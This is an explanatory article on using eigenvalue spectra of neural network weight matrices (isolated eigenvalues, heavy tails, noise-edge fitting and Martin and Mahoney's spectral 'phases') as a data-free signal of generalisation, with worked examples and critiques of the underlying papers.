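# Isolated eigenvalues and heavy tails in neural network weight matrices as a signal of generalisation

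## What the eigenvalues of a weight matrix are, and what Martin and Mahoney claimed

A neural network stores what it has learned in weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The eigenvalues computed from a weight matrix describe how strongly it stretches the data that pass through it. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2018), Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney reported that these eigenvalues indicate how well training has worked. In small or older networks, they found a few eigenvalues separate from a mass that looks like random noise. In large, accurate networks, they found a heavy tail, meaning that the whole distribution trails off slowly towards large values. They later used the shape of that tail to compute a score intended to predict a network's accuracy without test data.

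Researchers still disagree about the idea. In October 2026, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues offered a statistical explanation of its success in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. A month later, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist argued in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* that such scores have no connection with performance.

### Layers, batches and test accuracy

A neural network processes an input, such as an image written as a list of numbers, in steps called layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a weight matrix W, adds a list of learned numbers called biases, and applies a simple fixed function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The output is the input to the next layer. LeNet5, a 1998 network that reads handwritten digits, has a layer that turns 2,450 numbers into 500, so its W is 2,450 by 500 and has about 1.2 million weights.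 The corresponding matrix in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is 9,216 by 4,096 and has nearly 38 million.

Training usually starts from random weights. The training program repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, measures the error in the network's answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error. The engineer chooses the batch size, which may be anything from two examples to several hundred or more. Because each matrix starts as random noise, one can look for the effects of training by checking where the finished matrix no longer resembles noise.

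Generalisation is how well a trained network does on data it did not train on. The usual measure is test accuracy, the share of correct answers on a test set of examples held back from training, because a network can do well on its training examples just by memorising them. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Martin and Mahoney retrained LeNet5, which reached 100.00% on the training digits and 99.25% on the test digits, a gap of 0.75 percentage points. A network that scored 60% on both sets would have no gap but would be far worse than LeNet5, so a small gap alone does not make a network good.

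Martin and Mahoney's score is meant to predict test accuracy. Their 2018 preprint uses the phrase "Generalization Gap", but only for the observation that networks generalise better when trained with smaller batches. The journal version calls this the "Large-Batch Generalization Gap".

### From a matrix to its spectrum

Multiplying by a matrix stretches some directions more than others. If one feeds in every list of length 1, the outputs trace out an ellipse (or its equivalent in more dimensions), and the singular values of W are the lengths of that ellipse's half-axes. Martin and Mahoney work with a closely related set of numbers. For a matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, they form the M by M matrix

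X = (1/N) WᵀW,

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The eigenvalues of X are the numbers λ for which some non-zero list v satisfies Xv = λv, so that X stretches v without turning it. Together they are the spectrum. Each one equals a squared singular value of W divided by N. If a layer's table is wider than it is tall, one can turn it on its side first, since this leaves the singular values unchanged.

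A 2 by 2 case shows the whole procedure. Let W have the rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1). Its columns are then (2, −1) and (2, 1). The entries of WᵀW are the products of these columns with each other:

- first column with itself: 2×2 + (−1)×(−1) = 5
- first column with second: 2×2 + (−1)×1 = 3
- second column with itself: 2×2 + 1×1 = 5

Dividing by N = 2 gives a matrix X with rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Its eigenvalues solve (2.5 − λ)² − 1.5² = 0, so they are 4 and 1. The corresponding eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), since X times (1, 1) is (4, 4) and X times (1, −1) is (1, −1).

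The singular values of W are the factors by which it stretches (1, 1) and (1, −1). W turns (1, 1), which has length √2, into (4, 0), which has length 4, so the first factor is about 2.83. It turns (1, −1), also of length √2, into (0, −2), so the second is about 1.41. Their squares are 8 and 2, and halving these gives 4 and 1 again.

The eigenvalues add up to 5, which is also the sum of the squared weights (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) divided by N. This equality holds for every matrix, so the overall size of the weights fixes the total, and the spectrum shows how that total is spread across the layer's directions. Two layers with weights of the same overall size can have very different spectra, one almost even and the other with a large share of the total in a few directions. Doubling every weight makes each eigenvalue four times as large but leaves the ratio between them at 4 to 1. Measures of how large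 the eigenvalues are (scale metrics) therefore give different information from measures of how they are distributed (shape metrics).

A real layer has enough eigenvalues to plot as a histogram. The LeNet5 layer has 500 and the AlexNet layer has 4,096. Martin and Mahoney left out LeNet5's final layer because it has only ten.

Papers differ on whether to include the factor 1/N. Martin and Mahoney define X = WᵀW/N but write X = WᵀW elsewhere in the same text, while Mason-Williams and colleagues use WᵀW throughout. The factor does not affect the shape of the spectrum, but it changes any score that includes the size of the largest eigenvalue. Since N can be in the thousands, scores from two papers may not be comparable. From here on, X always includes the factor.

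### Why a score from the weights alone would be useful

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, start from the common situation in which a network's accuracy cannot be measured on test data. A company may want to use, compress or adapt a network that someone else trained, without access to the training data, the test data or the training settings. Good labelled data can be too expensive to collect. For some products, such as chatbots, no single test score measures what users want. Wilson and colleagues add that developers of large general-purpose models often do not disclose their training data, and that measures requiring a pass through a very large training set can take too much computation even for those who have the data.

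Martin and Mahoney gave another reason in 2018. Developers adjust a network's many settings after seeing its test score, so information about the test set leaks into training, and the score overstates how well the network will do on new data.

A data-free metric, which is computed from the weights without training or test data, would avoid these problems. Martin's open-source program WeightWatcher computes several such metrics for a network in a few lines of Python code. But a data-free metric can't depend on which test the user has in mind, so it is most plausible for comparing models. The documentation recommends using WeightWatcher to rank a series of models with similar training data and the same or related architectures. Martin, Peng and Mahoney likewise write that they do not aim to evaluate a single model.

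### The two authors and their papers

Martin is the founder and chief scientist of Calculation Consulting, a machine-learning consultancy that publishes WeightWatcher, according to TWIML AI's profile *Charles Martin*. Users had downloaded WeightWatcher about 600,000 times by 2026, when version 0.7.7 came out, according to pepy.tech's *weightwatcher* page. Mahoney teaches statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, and also works at the International Computer Science Institute and Berkeley Lab. According to Berkeley Lab, his doctorate was in computational statistical mechanics. Statistical mechanics is the physics of very large numbers of interacting parts, and much of the theory's vocabulary, including its "phases" of training, comes from that field.

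The long paper appeared as a preprint in October 2018. A short version, Martin and Mahoney's *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), followed in January 2019. That June it became a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Mahoney and Martin's *Traditional and Heavy Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), with the author order reversed. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* received the long paper in April 2020 and published it in June 2021.

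The paper's wording was more careful by 2021. The 2018 abstract says that an experiment with batch sizes "provides an explanation" for the advantage of small batches. The 2021 abstract leaves that sentence out, and the body of the article says only that the results "suggest an explanation".

The attempt to predict test accuracy came after the long paper. A footnote in the paper's January 2019 version mentions it as newer work, and Martin, Peng and Mahoney published the large trial of it in *Nature Communications* in July 2021.

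### Three claims under one name

Martin and Mahoney set out to explain a puzzle. Large networks have enough weights to memorise their training data, and yet they generalise. In older kinds of statistical modelling, the modeller prevents memorising by regularisation, for instance by adding a penalty for large weights. Martin and Mahoney proposed that training does something similar by itself, limiting a network's effective complexity and leaving a heavy-tailed spectrum as the trace. They call this heavy-tailed self-regularisation. It combines three claims:

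- (a) Training pulls some eigenvalues out of a random-looking bulk.
- (b) Large, accurate networks have heavy-tailed spectra.
- (c) A number read off the tail ranks networks by test accuracy.

Later authors often treat these claims as one, although each needs its own evidence. For example, the background section of *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) goes from the finding that trained networks are not random, to heavy tails, to a range of tail values that marks a network as well regularised, all within a few sentences.

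Isolated eigenvalues are part of claim (a), the one about training. Martin and Mahoney's simplest case is a small network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. Before training, the eigenvalues of one 512 by 512 layer all lay between 0 and about 3.2, with a sharp upper edge, as the Marchenko-Pastur law for the spectrum of pure noise predicts. After training, most still formed a bulk of about the same width, but several stood well above it, the largest at about 7.2. The sum of the eigenvalues had hardly changed. LeNet5 showed the same pattern, with a bulk that ended near 3.5 and a few isolated eigenvalues between about 5 and 25. Martin and Mahoney treat the bulk as noise and the isolated eigenvalues as the part that carries what the network learned. Anyone who saves the starting weights can check whether such eigenvalues appeared during training, but showing that they hold what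 was learned takes further work.

In AlexNet, by contrast, Martin and Mahoney found no clear edge where the noise stopped in the three large final layers. The spectrum of the first of these layers ran on without a break up to about 30, and for the second they could find no noise curve that fitted well. Without an edge, there is no clean way to call an eigenvalue isolated. They saw similar heavy tails in 84 layers from other image and language networks. This is good evidence that heavy tails were common in the successful networks of the time, but weaker evidence that the tails are related to success, because a survey of good networks cannot show whether bad ones have them too. Martin and Mahoney say they "speculate" that all large and well-optimised networks will have such spectra.

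In Martin and Mahoney's theory, isolated eigenvalues mark an intermediate state and heavy tails mark the best one, which they describe as "high-quality". An isolated eigenvalue is therefore a sign that a layer has learned something, but not that the network is among the best. LeNet5, which classified 99.25% of its test digits correctly, shows that a network can stop at the intermediate state and still be very accurate on an easy task.

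Claim (c), that networks can be ranked by the tail, is much stronger. To rank them, one fits a curve to the tail of each layer's spectrum and estimates its exponent, alpha, which is smaller when the tail is heavier. A network's score is the average over its layers of alpha, or of a variant weighted by the size of the largest eigenvalue, and a lower score should go with higher test accuracy. Martin, Peng and Mahoney tried such scores on hundreds of public models, using published accuracies. The ranking could fail even if every good network had a heavy tail, since differences among heavy tails might be unrelated to accuracy. It could also succeed for reasons outside the theory, for example if deeper networks in a series happened to have both lower scores and higher accuracy.

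## How to tell an isolated eigenvalue from random noise

To count the isolated eigenvalues in a trained layer, one has to know how large the eigenvalues from noise alone can be. A matrix of purely random weights also has some eigenvalues well above the average, so a large eigenvalue is not necessarily isolated. Random matrix theory gives a formula for the spectrum of pure noise to compare with the layer's spectrum.

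### The spectrum of pure noise

Suppose that every entry of an N by M matrix W is an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ². The columns of W are then unrelated, and on average X is a matrix with σ² on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whose eigenvalues all equal σ². In any actual matrix, some columns resemble each other a little by chance, which spreads the eigenvalues out around σ². The spread is wider when the ratio Q = N/M, the length of the columns divided by their number, is smaller.

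Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the spread in 1967. Their law says that in a very large noise matrix the density of eigenvalues at the value λ is

ρ(λ) = Q/(2πσ²) × √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ

for λ between the two edges

λ₊ = σ²(1 + 1/√Q)² and λ₋ = σ²(1 − 1/√Q)²,

and zero everywhere else. With σ² = 1, the eigenvalues of a square matrix run from 0 to 4. For Q = 4 they run from 0.25 to 2.25, and for Q = 100 from 0.81 to 1.21. The weights need not follow a bell curve. Any distribution with a finite variance gives the same limit, provided the entries are independent and all come from it.

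The shape of the layer fixes Q, so the noise variance σ² is the only unknown, and choosing an upper edge determines it. In the LeNet5 layer that Martin and Mahoney analysed, W is 2,450 by 500, so Q = 4.9 and (1 + 1/√Q)² is about 2.11. They put the upper edge at about 3.5, which implies that σ² is 3.5/2.11, or about 1.66. The lower edge should then be near 0.5.

A variance of 1.66 is far too large for actual weights. The common Glorot scheme draws a network's starting weights with variance 2/(N + M), which is 0.00068 for this layer. Multiplying by N gives 1.66. So the plotted eigenvalues appear to be those of WᵀW without the factor 1/N, which is the same as multiplying every weight by √N before computing X. If the layer did start from the Glorot scheme, the match also means the bulk still had the variance of the starting noise after training. The formulas hold with either scaling.

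The edge is exact only for an infinitely large matrix. In a finite one, the largest noise eigenvalue lands slightly above or below it, and its position follows the Tracy-Widom distribution. The typical deviation shrinks in proportion to M to the power −2/3, and Martin and Mahoney put it at no more than about 0.02 for the layers they studied, where M was roughly 400 or more. A more explicit formula for its scale, which Ke, Ma and Lin (2020), in *Estimation of the number of spiked eigenvalues in a covariance matrix*, use to set a cut-off, is

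σ² × N^(−2/3) × Q^(1/6) × (1 + 1/√Q)^(4/3).

The typical deviation for the LeNet5 layer is also 0.02. The isolated eigenvalues there start at about 5, which is 1.5 above the edge, or about 75 times the typical deviation, and chance does not produce gaps that large. A small share of the layer's eigenvalues lies between 3.5 and 5, which Martin and Mahoney describe as "bleeding out" of the bulk. Most of these are also too far above the edge to be explained by chance, but no gap separates them from the noise, and whether to count them depends on how one sets the edge.

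### Soft rank and stable rank

The soft rank is one of two numbers Martin and Mahoney use to summarise how far a layer has moved from noise. It is the bulk edge divided by the largest eigenvalue, λ₊/λ_max. Pure noise has a soft rank of 1. The LeNet5 layer, with its edge at 3.5 and its largest eigenvalue at about 25, has a soft rank of about 0.14. If the spectrum has no recognisable edge, as in a fully heavy-tailed layer, Martin and Mahoney set the soft rank to zero.

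The stable rank is the sum of all the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, and it can be computed without a noise curve. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the stable rank is the number of eigenvalues, and if one is far larger than the rest combined, it is close to 1. A noise matrix of LeNet5's shape would have a stable rank of about 500/2.11, or 237. In the trained layer, the bulk adds up to roughly 500 × 1.66 = 830. Dividing that by the largest eigenvalue, 25, gives about 33, and the isolated eigenvalues add a little more. The ordinary rank, which counts the non-zero singular values, does not show this change, since nearly every trained matrix that Martin and Mahoney examined kept its full rank.

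The soft rank and the stable rank are both shape metrics. Of the isolated eigenvalues, the soft rank uses only the largest, so a layer with one eigenvalue at 25 and a layer with twenty at 25 have the same soft rank if their bulks are the same. If the bulk eigenvalues sum to 830, the stable rank is about 34 for the first layer and 53 for the second, which makes the layer with more isolated eigenvalues look closer to noise. Any error in the fitted bulk edge also causes an error in the soft rank.

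### How strong a signal must be to show

Martin and Mahoney model a trained matrix as noise plus a learned signal, W = W_rand + Δ. The simplest signal has rank one, meaning that every row of Δ is a multiple of the same list of numbers. Its size is its norm |Δ|, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. One might expect any such signal to add an eigenvalue above the bulk, but a weak one leaves no trace in the spectrum. With noise of variance 1, the signal produces an isolated eigenvalue only if

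|Δ| > (NM)^(1/4),

and the eigenvalue then sits at

λ = (1/Q + |Δ|²/N) × (1 + N/|Δ|²).

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved a general form of this result for many kinds of noise and calculated how closely the top singular vectors line up with the signal. Below the threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the noise and its vectors carry no information about the signal.

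For a 2,000 by 500 matrix with unit-variance noise, the threshold is the fourth root of 2,000 × 500, or about 31.6. The noise has a top singular value of √2000 + √500, or about 67, so a signal less than half as strong as the noise by that measure can still produce an isolated eigenvalue. The bulk edge is at 2.25. The table gives the formulas' results for signals of five sizes. The last column is the squared overlap between the top eigenvector of X and the signal's direction, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are unrelated.

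| Norm of the signal | Eigenvalue of the signal without noise | Largest eigenvalue with noise | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.45 | 2.25 (the edge) | 0 |
| 35 | 0.61 | 2.27 | 0.24 |
| 45 | 1.01 | 2.51 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 1.80 | 3.19 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 6.30 | 0.94 |

A signal of norm 60 would have an eigenvalue of only 1.8 on its own, well inside the noise bulk, but the noise raises it to 3.19. The noise adds about 1 on average in every direction, which brings the eigenvalue to 2.8. The remaining 0.39 arises because the top eigenvector can tilt slightly towards directions in which the noise is strong. An isolated eigenvalue therefore overstates the strength of the signal behind it, most of all near the threshold. A filtering method in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) corrects for this by shrinking the large singular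 values as well as deleting the small ones.

The signal of norm 60 is invisible in the individual weights. Spread evenly over a million entries, it changes each by 0.06, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. It holds only 0.36% of the total squared weight. A signal at the detection threshold holds a share of 1/√(NM), which is 0.1% for this matrix, about 0.09% for a layer of LeNet5's size, and 0.016% for one the size of AlexNet's 9,216 by 4,096 layer. Signals that hold a smaller share of the total squared weight can therefore be detected in larger layers.

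In practice, a signal has to be somewhat stronger than the threshold to be detected. At norm 35 the eigenvalue is only 0.02 above the edge, while the largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates randomly by about 0.014 for a matrix of this size, so a single matrix is not enough to detect such a signal reliably.

The absence of isolated eigenvalues is thus weak evidence that a layer has learned nothing, because the layer could contain many rank-one signals just below the threshold. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, describe a more extreme case, in which one network with random weights labels the training examples and a second network of the same design is trained to copy it. If the copy is perfect, the second network's weights contain everything there was to learn, but they look random because the first network's weights were random.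 Martin and Mahoney likewise warn that a weight matrix that fits the noise law well is not necessarily random.

The threshold also depends on assumptions that training may violate. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi assume that the signal is independent of the noise and that the number of signals stays fixed as the matrix grows. In a network, each training step depends on the current weights, including the leftover noise, so the signal may depend on the noise. The learned part may not have low rank either. Afanasiev, Berlyand and Kiyashko (2025), in *Asymptotic behavior of eigenvalues of large rank perturbations of large random matrices*, extended the analysis to signals of full rank whose number of isolated eigenvalues grows with the matrix, but they did so for square symmetric matrices, and weight matrices are almost never symmetric. The formulas above are best treated as a guide to how a simple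 signal would behave.

### Fitting the edge by eye

Unlike in these examples, the noise variance in a trained layer is unknown, and the largest eigenvalues distort any simple estimate of it. Martin and Mahoney held Q at its true value, adjusted σ, and judged the fit by looking at the plot.

In their own example, this choice doubled the number of eigenvalues outside the bulk. They trained MiniAlexNet, a small image classifier, ten times with the same settings. They averaged the spectra of one 4,096 by 384 layer, which has 384 eigenvalues, and fitted the noise curve in two ways. In the first fit, they placed the edge where the bulk visibly ends. The curve then predicted more eigenvalues just below the edge than there were, and nine eigenvalues stood above it. In the second, they matched the curve to the density just below the edge. This lowered the edge, left a thin shelf of eigenvalues just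 above it, and raised the number outside the bulk to 18.

Martin and Mahoney prefer the second fit, provided that the bulk follows the Marchenko-Pastur law, but note that the difference is hard to see in a single run. Repeated runs give a smoother average histogram and show how much the largest eigenvalue varies, which helps to distinguish an isolated eigenvalue from a random fluctuation at the edge of the bulk. This is impossible with a downloaded model, which has only one matrix per layer. A count such as "nine isolated eigenvalues" therefore depends on the fitting rule as well as the matrix. The nine eigenvalues far from the bulk count as isolated under either rule, but the status of the other nine depends on which rule is used.

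Thamm and colleagues used a less strict version of the Marchenko-Pastur law for a trained 512 by 512 layer whose spectrum departed from the standard curve. They set the lower edge at the smallest observed singular value and fitted the upper edge and the variance separately, although the strict law ties them together. They interpret the extra parameter as an estimate of how much of the spectrum still behaves like noise. The bulk then fits well, but an extra parameter always makes a fit easier, and the edge is no longer tied to a single noise variance.

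They also used two tests that do not depend on the fitted curve. The first examines the gaps between neighbouring singular values, rescaled so that their average is 1. In random matrices these gaps follow a known distribution, in which very small gaps are rare. In every layer they tested, from their own networks to AlexNet and VGG19, the gaps were consistent with that distribution. AlexNet passed even though Martin and Mahoney found no good noise curve for one of its layers. The test therefore gives little information about the overall shape of a spectrum, and passing it does not establish where the edge is.

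The second test checks whether the entries of each singular vector follow a bell curve, as they should if the vector is noise. Thamm and colleagues found that only the vectors for the largest singular values deviated from it. This gives an independent way to find where the noise ends, although the change is gradual and they averaged over 15 neighbouring values to see it.

### The shuffling control

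Another way to estimate the noise is to shuffle all the entries of W at random and compute the spectrum again. Shuffling keeps every weight, and therefore the sum of the eigenvalues, but destroys any pattern in how the weights are arranged. If an eigenvalue stands above the bulk only in the original matrix, the arrangement produced it. If isolated eigenvalues remain after shuffling, the cause is the size of individual weights (a case that later work links to overfitting). Martin and Mahoney recommend at least 100 shuffles. The shuffled MiniAlexNet layer fitted the noise law well and had a sharp edge, which suggests that the layer is large enough for the law to apply.

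Shuffling spreads the signal's squared weight over the whole matrix as if it were noise, so the shuffled edge is always somewhat too high. In the LeNet5 layer, the largest eigenvalue of about 25 alone adds 25/500 = 0.05 to the average eigenvalue, and so about 0.1 to the shuffled edge, which is five times the random fluctuation.

When there are several strong signals, the error can hide weaker ones. Suppose the 2,000 by 500 matrix contains ten signals of norm 100. They raise the average eigenvalue from 1 to 1.1 and the shuffled edge from 2.25 to about 2.48. An eleventh signal of norm 42 would produce an eigenvalue at 2.42, which a researcher using the shuffled edge would call noise. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves a related result for a standard statistical method that scrambles each column of a data table separately. The method reliably finds the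 large components but does not select the smaller ones.

Martin and Mahoney suggest correcting the shuffled variance by subtracting the sum of the isolated eigenvalues divided by M. In the example with ten signals, each produces an eigenvalue of 6.3, so the corrected variance is 1.1 − 63/500, or about 0.97, and the edge is 2.19. This edge is slightly too low because the correction divides by 500 when only 490 eigenvalues remain in the bulk. The correction also requires deciding beforehand which eigenvalues are isolated, which the control was supposed to determine.

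Shuffling also assumes that the noise is equally strong throughout the matrix. If some rows or columns are noisier than others, shuffling all the entries together erases the difference, so the shuffled spectrum no longer represents the noise accurately. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) shows that shuffling entries within each column can fail badly when the noise is uneven. The paper's alternative is to keep each entry in place and flip its sign with probability one half, which breaks up patterns while preserving the noise level of every entry. This method would apply equally well to weight matrices, as long as the noise is roughly symmetric around zero.

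### Fitting the edge automatically

In 2018 Martin and Mahoney described the best way to automate the edge as an open question. Ke and colleagues developed a method for general data tables that other researchers have since applied to networks. They call it BEMA, for bulk eigenvalue matching analysis. It relies on the fact that a few strong signals hardly affect the eigenvalues in the middle of the spectrum. For a weight matrix, it works as follows:

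1. Sort the eigenvalues and set aside the top 20% and the bottom 20%.
2. For each remaining eigenvalue, look up the value that the Marchenko-Pastur law with σ² = 1 predicts at the same rank.
3. Plot the observed values against the predicted ones and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope is the estimate of σ².
4. Compute λ₊ from σ² and add a small margin from the Tracy-Widom distribution, so that the largest noise eigenvalue exceeds the cut-off only with a chosen probability, usually 10%.
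5. Count the eigenvalues above the cut-off.

Without the margin in step 4, the largest noise eigenvalue would exceed the edge in about one case out of six. Ke and colleagues simulated a matrix with 1,000 rows, 500 columns, a noise variance of 2 and ten planted signals. They estimated the variance at 2.04 and counted ten isolated eigenvalues, while the usual method of looking for a bend in the plot of sorted eigenvalues gave 6, 7, 10 or 11. The planted signals also pushed the noise eigenvalues near the top of the bulk above the fitted curve, so some distortion near the edge is normal and does not by itself mean that there are more signals.

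A second version of BEMA allows the noise to differ between columns. It estimates the average variance of the noise and how uneven it is, then simulates 500 noise matrices with those properties to find the cut-off. This version is needed when the points in the plot from step 3 do not lie on a line through the origin. Ke and colleagues also obtain a confidence interval for the number of isolated eigenvalues by varying the probability in step 4. For a case like MiniAlexNet, where the count could be 9 or 18, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number, although this interval covers only random fluctuation and not the possibility that the noise model is wrong.

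Shmalo, Jenkins and Krupchytskyi (2023), in *Deep Learning Weight Pruning with RMT-SVD*, used BEMA to decide which singular values to remove from networks that recognise handwritten digits. They first tested it on the sum of a random matrix and a known fixed matrix, where the correct edge was 4, and got approximately that value. The share of eigenvalues set aside in step 1 made little difference once it was large enough. Changing the probability in step 4 moved the cut-off as intended.

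BEMA produces an edge for any spectrum, even those of AlexNet's large layers, which have no visible edge, because a straight line can be fitted to any set of points. Shmalo and colleagues therefore added a check. They compare the share of eigenvalues below each point with the share that the fitted law predicts, and reject the fit if the largest difference exceeds a tolerance. The tolerance is another choice, and they set it to 0.15, 0.012 and 0.1 in three of their experiments. The check can show that a bulk does not look like noise, but it covers only the middle eigenvalues that BEMA uses for the fit. It leaves out the top 20% of the spectrum, where a clean edge would differ from a slow decay into a tail.

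## The six spectral shapes and the batch-size experiment

After fitting a noise curve to a layer, Martin and Mahoney classify the layer by where its eigenvalues lie relative to the curve's edge. They distinguish five main shapes and one degenerate shape, which they call the "5+1 phases of training". In their noise-plus-signal model, the learned signal grows stronger and more complicated from one shape to the next. Much of the classification depends on how the histogram bends just above the edge. The Marchenko-Pastur density is concave at its upper edge because it drops steeply to zero there, whereas a tail is convex because it flattens out as it extends to the right.

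### The six shapes

In the random-like shape, the Marchenko-Pastur curve fits the whole spectrum, and the largest eigenvalue lies at the curve's edge, apart from the small deviation found in any finite matrix. The signal is absent or too weak to appear in the spectrum, so a layer can end up with this shape even in a network that classifies fairly well.

In the bleeding-out shape, the fit is still good for most of the spectrum, but a shelf of eigenvalues, more than expected by chance, lies at or just beyond the edge. The signal is of medium strength, near the threshold at which it first becomes visible. In spectra pooled over repeated runs, eigenvalues that a signal has pushed out form a small bell-shaped bump next to the bulk.

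In a layer with bulk plus spikes (isolated eigenvalues), at least one eigenvalue lies well above the edge, while the noise law still describes the rest. The signal is now strong but low-rank, meaning it consists of a few separate patterns. Martin and Mahoney compare this with Tikhonov regularisation, a classical technique that damps directions in the data whose strength falls below a level the modeller chooses. In the network, the bulk edge serves as that level, and training sets it automatically.

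Bulk decay begins when the bulk no longer has a clear edge, so the researcher has to pick one numerically. The histogram slopes off above the bulk in a convex curve, the isolated eigenvalues lie much further out, and even the best-fitting noise curve misses a large part of the spectrum. In the model, the signal contains correlations between weights that do not reduce to a few separate patterns.

The heavy-tailed shape has no usable edge. The soft rank is zero or close to it, and the stable rank is well above 1 but far below the number of eigenvalues. This shape is easiest to recognise on a log-log plot, where a power law appears as a straight line. In the model, a strongly correlated signal now makes up the large part of the matrix and noise the small part. Martin and Mahoney describe that signal with a random matrix whose entries follow a heavy-tailed distribution with density proportional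 to 1/x^(1+μ). On a log-log plot, the spectrum of AlexNet's last layer looked like that of such a random matrix with the same dimensions and μ = 2.5.

This random matrix is only a model of the real weights. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) points out that the eigenvalues of modern weight matrices have heavy tails while the individual weights do not. When μ lies between 2 and 4, the random matrix's entries have a finite variance, so the bulk of its spectrum still approaches the Marchenko-Pastur law as the matrix grows, and only a shrinking share of very large eigenvalues escapes it. The 2018 paper is therefore wrong to list a power law as the limiting spectrum for every μ below 4. Nearly all the large layers in that paper have μ between 2 and 4, so under its own model their heavy tails would be an effect of finite size.

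In rank collapse, the degenerate shape, a large share of the eigenvalues sits at zero and a few very large ones dominate, so the layer discards many of the directions in its input. Noise alone cannot cause this in a matrix with more rows than columns, because the lower edge λ₋ is above zero. Martin and Mahoney interpret rank collapse as a result of too much regularisation, and they produced it with an extreme penalty on large weights. Milder losses of rank also occur in good networks. Of the 24 dense layers Martin and Mahoney checked in image networks, six had a smallest singular value near zero, and in the worst case about 15% of the eigenvalues were at or near zero. These layers still had heavy tails, so the categories can overlap.

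The soft rank falls towards zero as the shapes go from random-like to heavy-tailed, and in the theory each step represents more self-regularisation. The order is meant for comparing finished networks as well as stages of one training run. Martin and Mahoney illustrated the progression over time with a hypothetical run. In a real run of MiniAlexNet with batches of 16, the spectrum of the 4,096 by 384 layer went from random-like to bulk plus spikes within a few epochs (passes through the training data). Its largest eigenvalue then rose from about 3 to about 4, but the spectrum kept the same shape.

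### LeNet5, AlexNet and InceptionV3

The main example of isolated eigenvalues in a fully trained network is LeNet5, which Martin and Mahoney retrained for 20 epochs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They labelled its 2,450 by 500 layer as bulk plus spikes with some bleeding-out.

In AlexNet, the three final layers without a clear edge are the dense layers (every input connects to every output). In the first, a noise curve covers a good part of the histogram but does not fill the peak, and the histogram slopes down convexly past the end of the curve. Martin and Mahoney call this bulk decay passing into a heavy tail. For the middle layer, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, no noise curve fitted well even when they adjusted both Q and σ, although the shape of the matrix should fix Q. Their best attempt predicted far more noise than the layer contained. The last layer, 4,096 by 1,000, connects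 to the 1,000 image categories. It departs from the noise law in the bulk and at the edge, but its tail is lighter than those of the other two layers (the fitted exponents are 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02).

Two errors in the papers can confuse anyone who checks this. The long paper swaps the words "convex" and "concave" in its description of the middle layer, and Martin and Mahoney's short version applies the same description to a 4,096 by 1,000 matrix.

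InceptionV3, a later image classifier, fits the scheme badly. One of its two dense layers, a 1,000 by 768 matrix, belongs to a side branch that also predicts the labels, and its eigenvalue histogram has two peaks. Placing the noise edge at 5 and counting everything above it as signal gave a terrible fit. Placing the edge at 10 gave a curve of roughly the right shape, but with too much noise near 5 and too little near 0. The largest eigenvalues reached about 30. The final layer, 2,048 by 1,000, has a faint second peak, no visible edge and a tail extending to about 23.

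Martin and Mahoney suggest that InceptionV3 was not fully optimised and that further refinement could produce a true heavy tail. But InceptionV3 is far more accurate than AlexNet, whose tails are clearer and heavier. The suggestion also makes the theory harder to test, because one could explain away any good network without a heavy tail as not yet fully optimised.

Their survey of public models also examines only dense layers, so it covers less than one might expect from the number of models. Many image networks of the time have just one dense layer, at the end. For example, a single 2,048 by 1,000 matrix represents ResNet152, which has 152 layers. The survey leaves convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and do most of the computation in such networks, for later work.

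### Changing only the batch size

Finished networks differ in size, design and training data, so a survey of them cannot show what produces each shape. Martin and Mahoney therefore trained one small network, MiniAlexNet, and varied only the batch size. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. MiniAlexNet has two convolutional layers followed by three dense ones, and they analysed the dense layers FC1 (4,096 by 384) and FC2 (384 by 192).

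Every run used a learning rate of 0.01, which sets the size of each weight update. An early-stopping rule based on the loss (the error that training minimises) ended runs before the limit of 100 epochs. Training used neither a penalty on large weights nor dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The batch sizes were 500, 250, 100, 50, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2, with ten runs pooled at each size. The table gives the results for FC1, and its last column shows how many weight updates fit into 100 epochs.

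| Batch size | Shape of the FC1 spectrum | Updates in 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 250 | Random-like | 10,000 and 20,000 |
| 100 | Bleeding-out | 50,000 |
| 32 | Bulk plus spikes | About 156,000 |
| Below 32 | Isolated eigenvalues grow and spread, leading to bulk decay | 312,500 (at 16) to 1,250,000 (at 4) |
| 2 | Heavy-tailed | 2,500,000 |

FC2 showed four of the five main shapes. In both layers, the soft rank and the stable rank fell as the batches became smaller, and test accuracy rose. Martin and Mahoney concluded that small batches make a network generalise better because they regularise it more strongly. They argue that a large batch averages over many examples and blurs fine correlations in the data, while small batches let training "squeeze out" more of these correlations.

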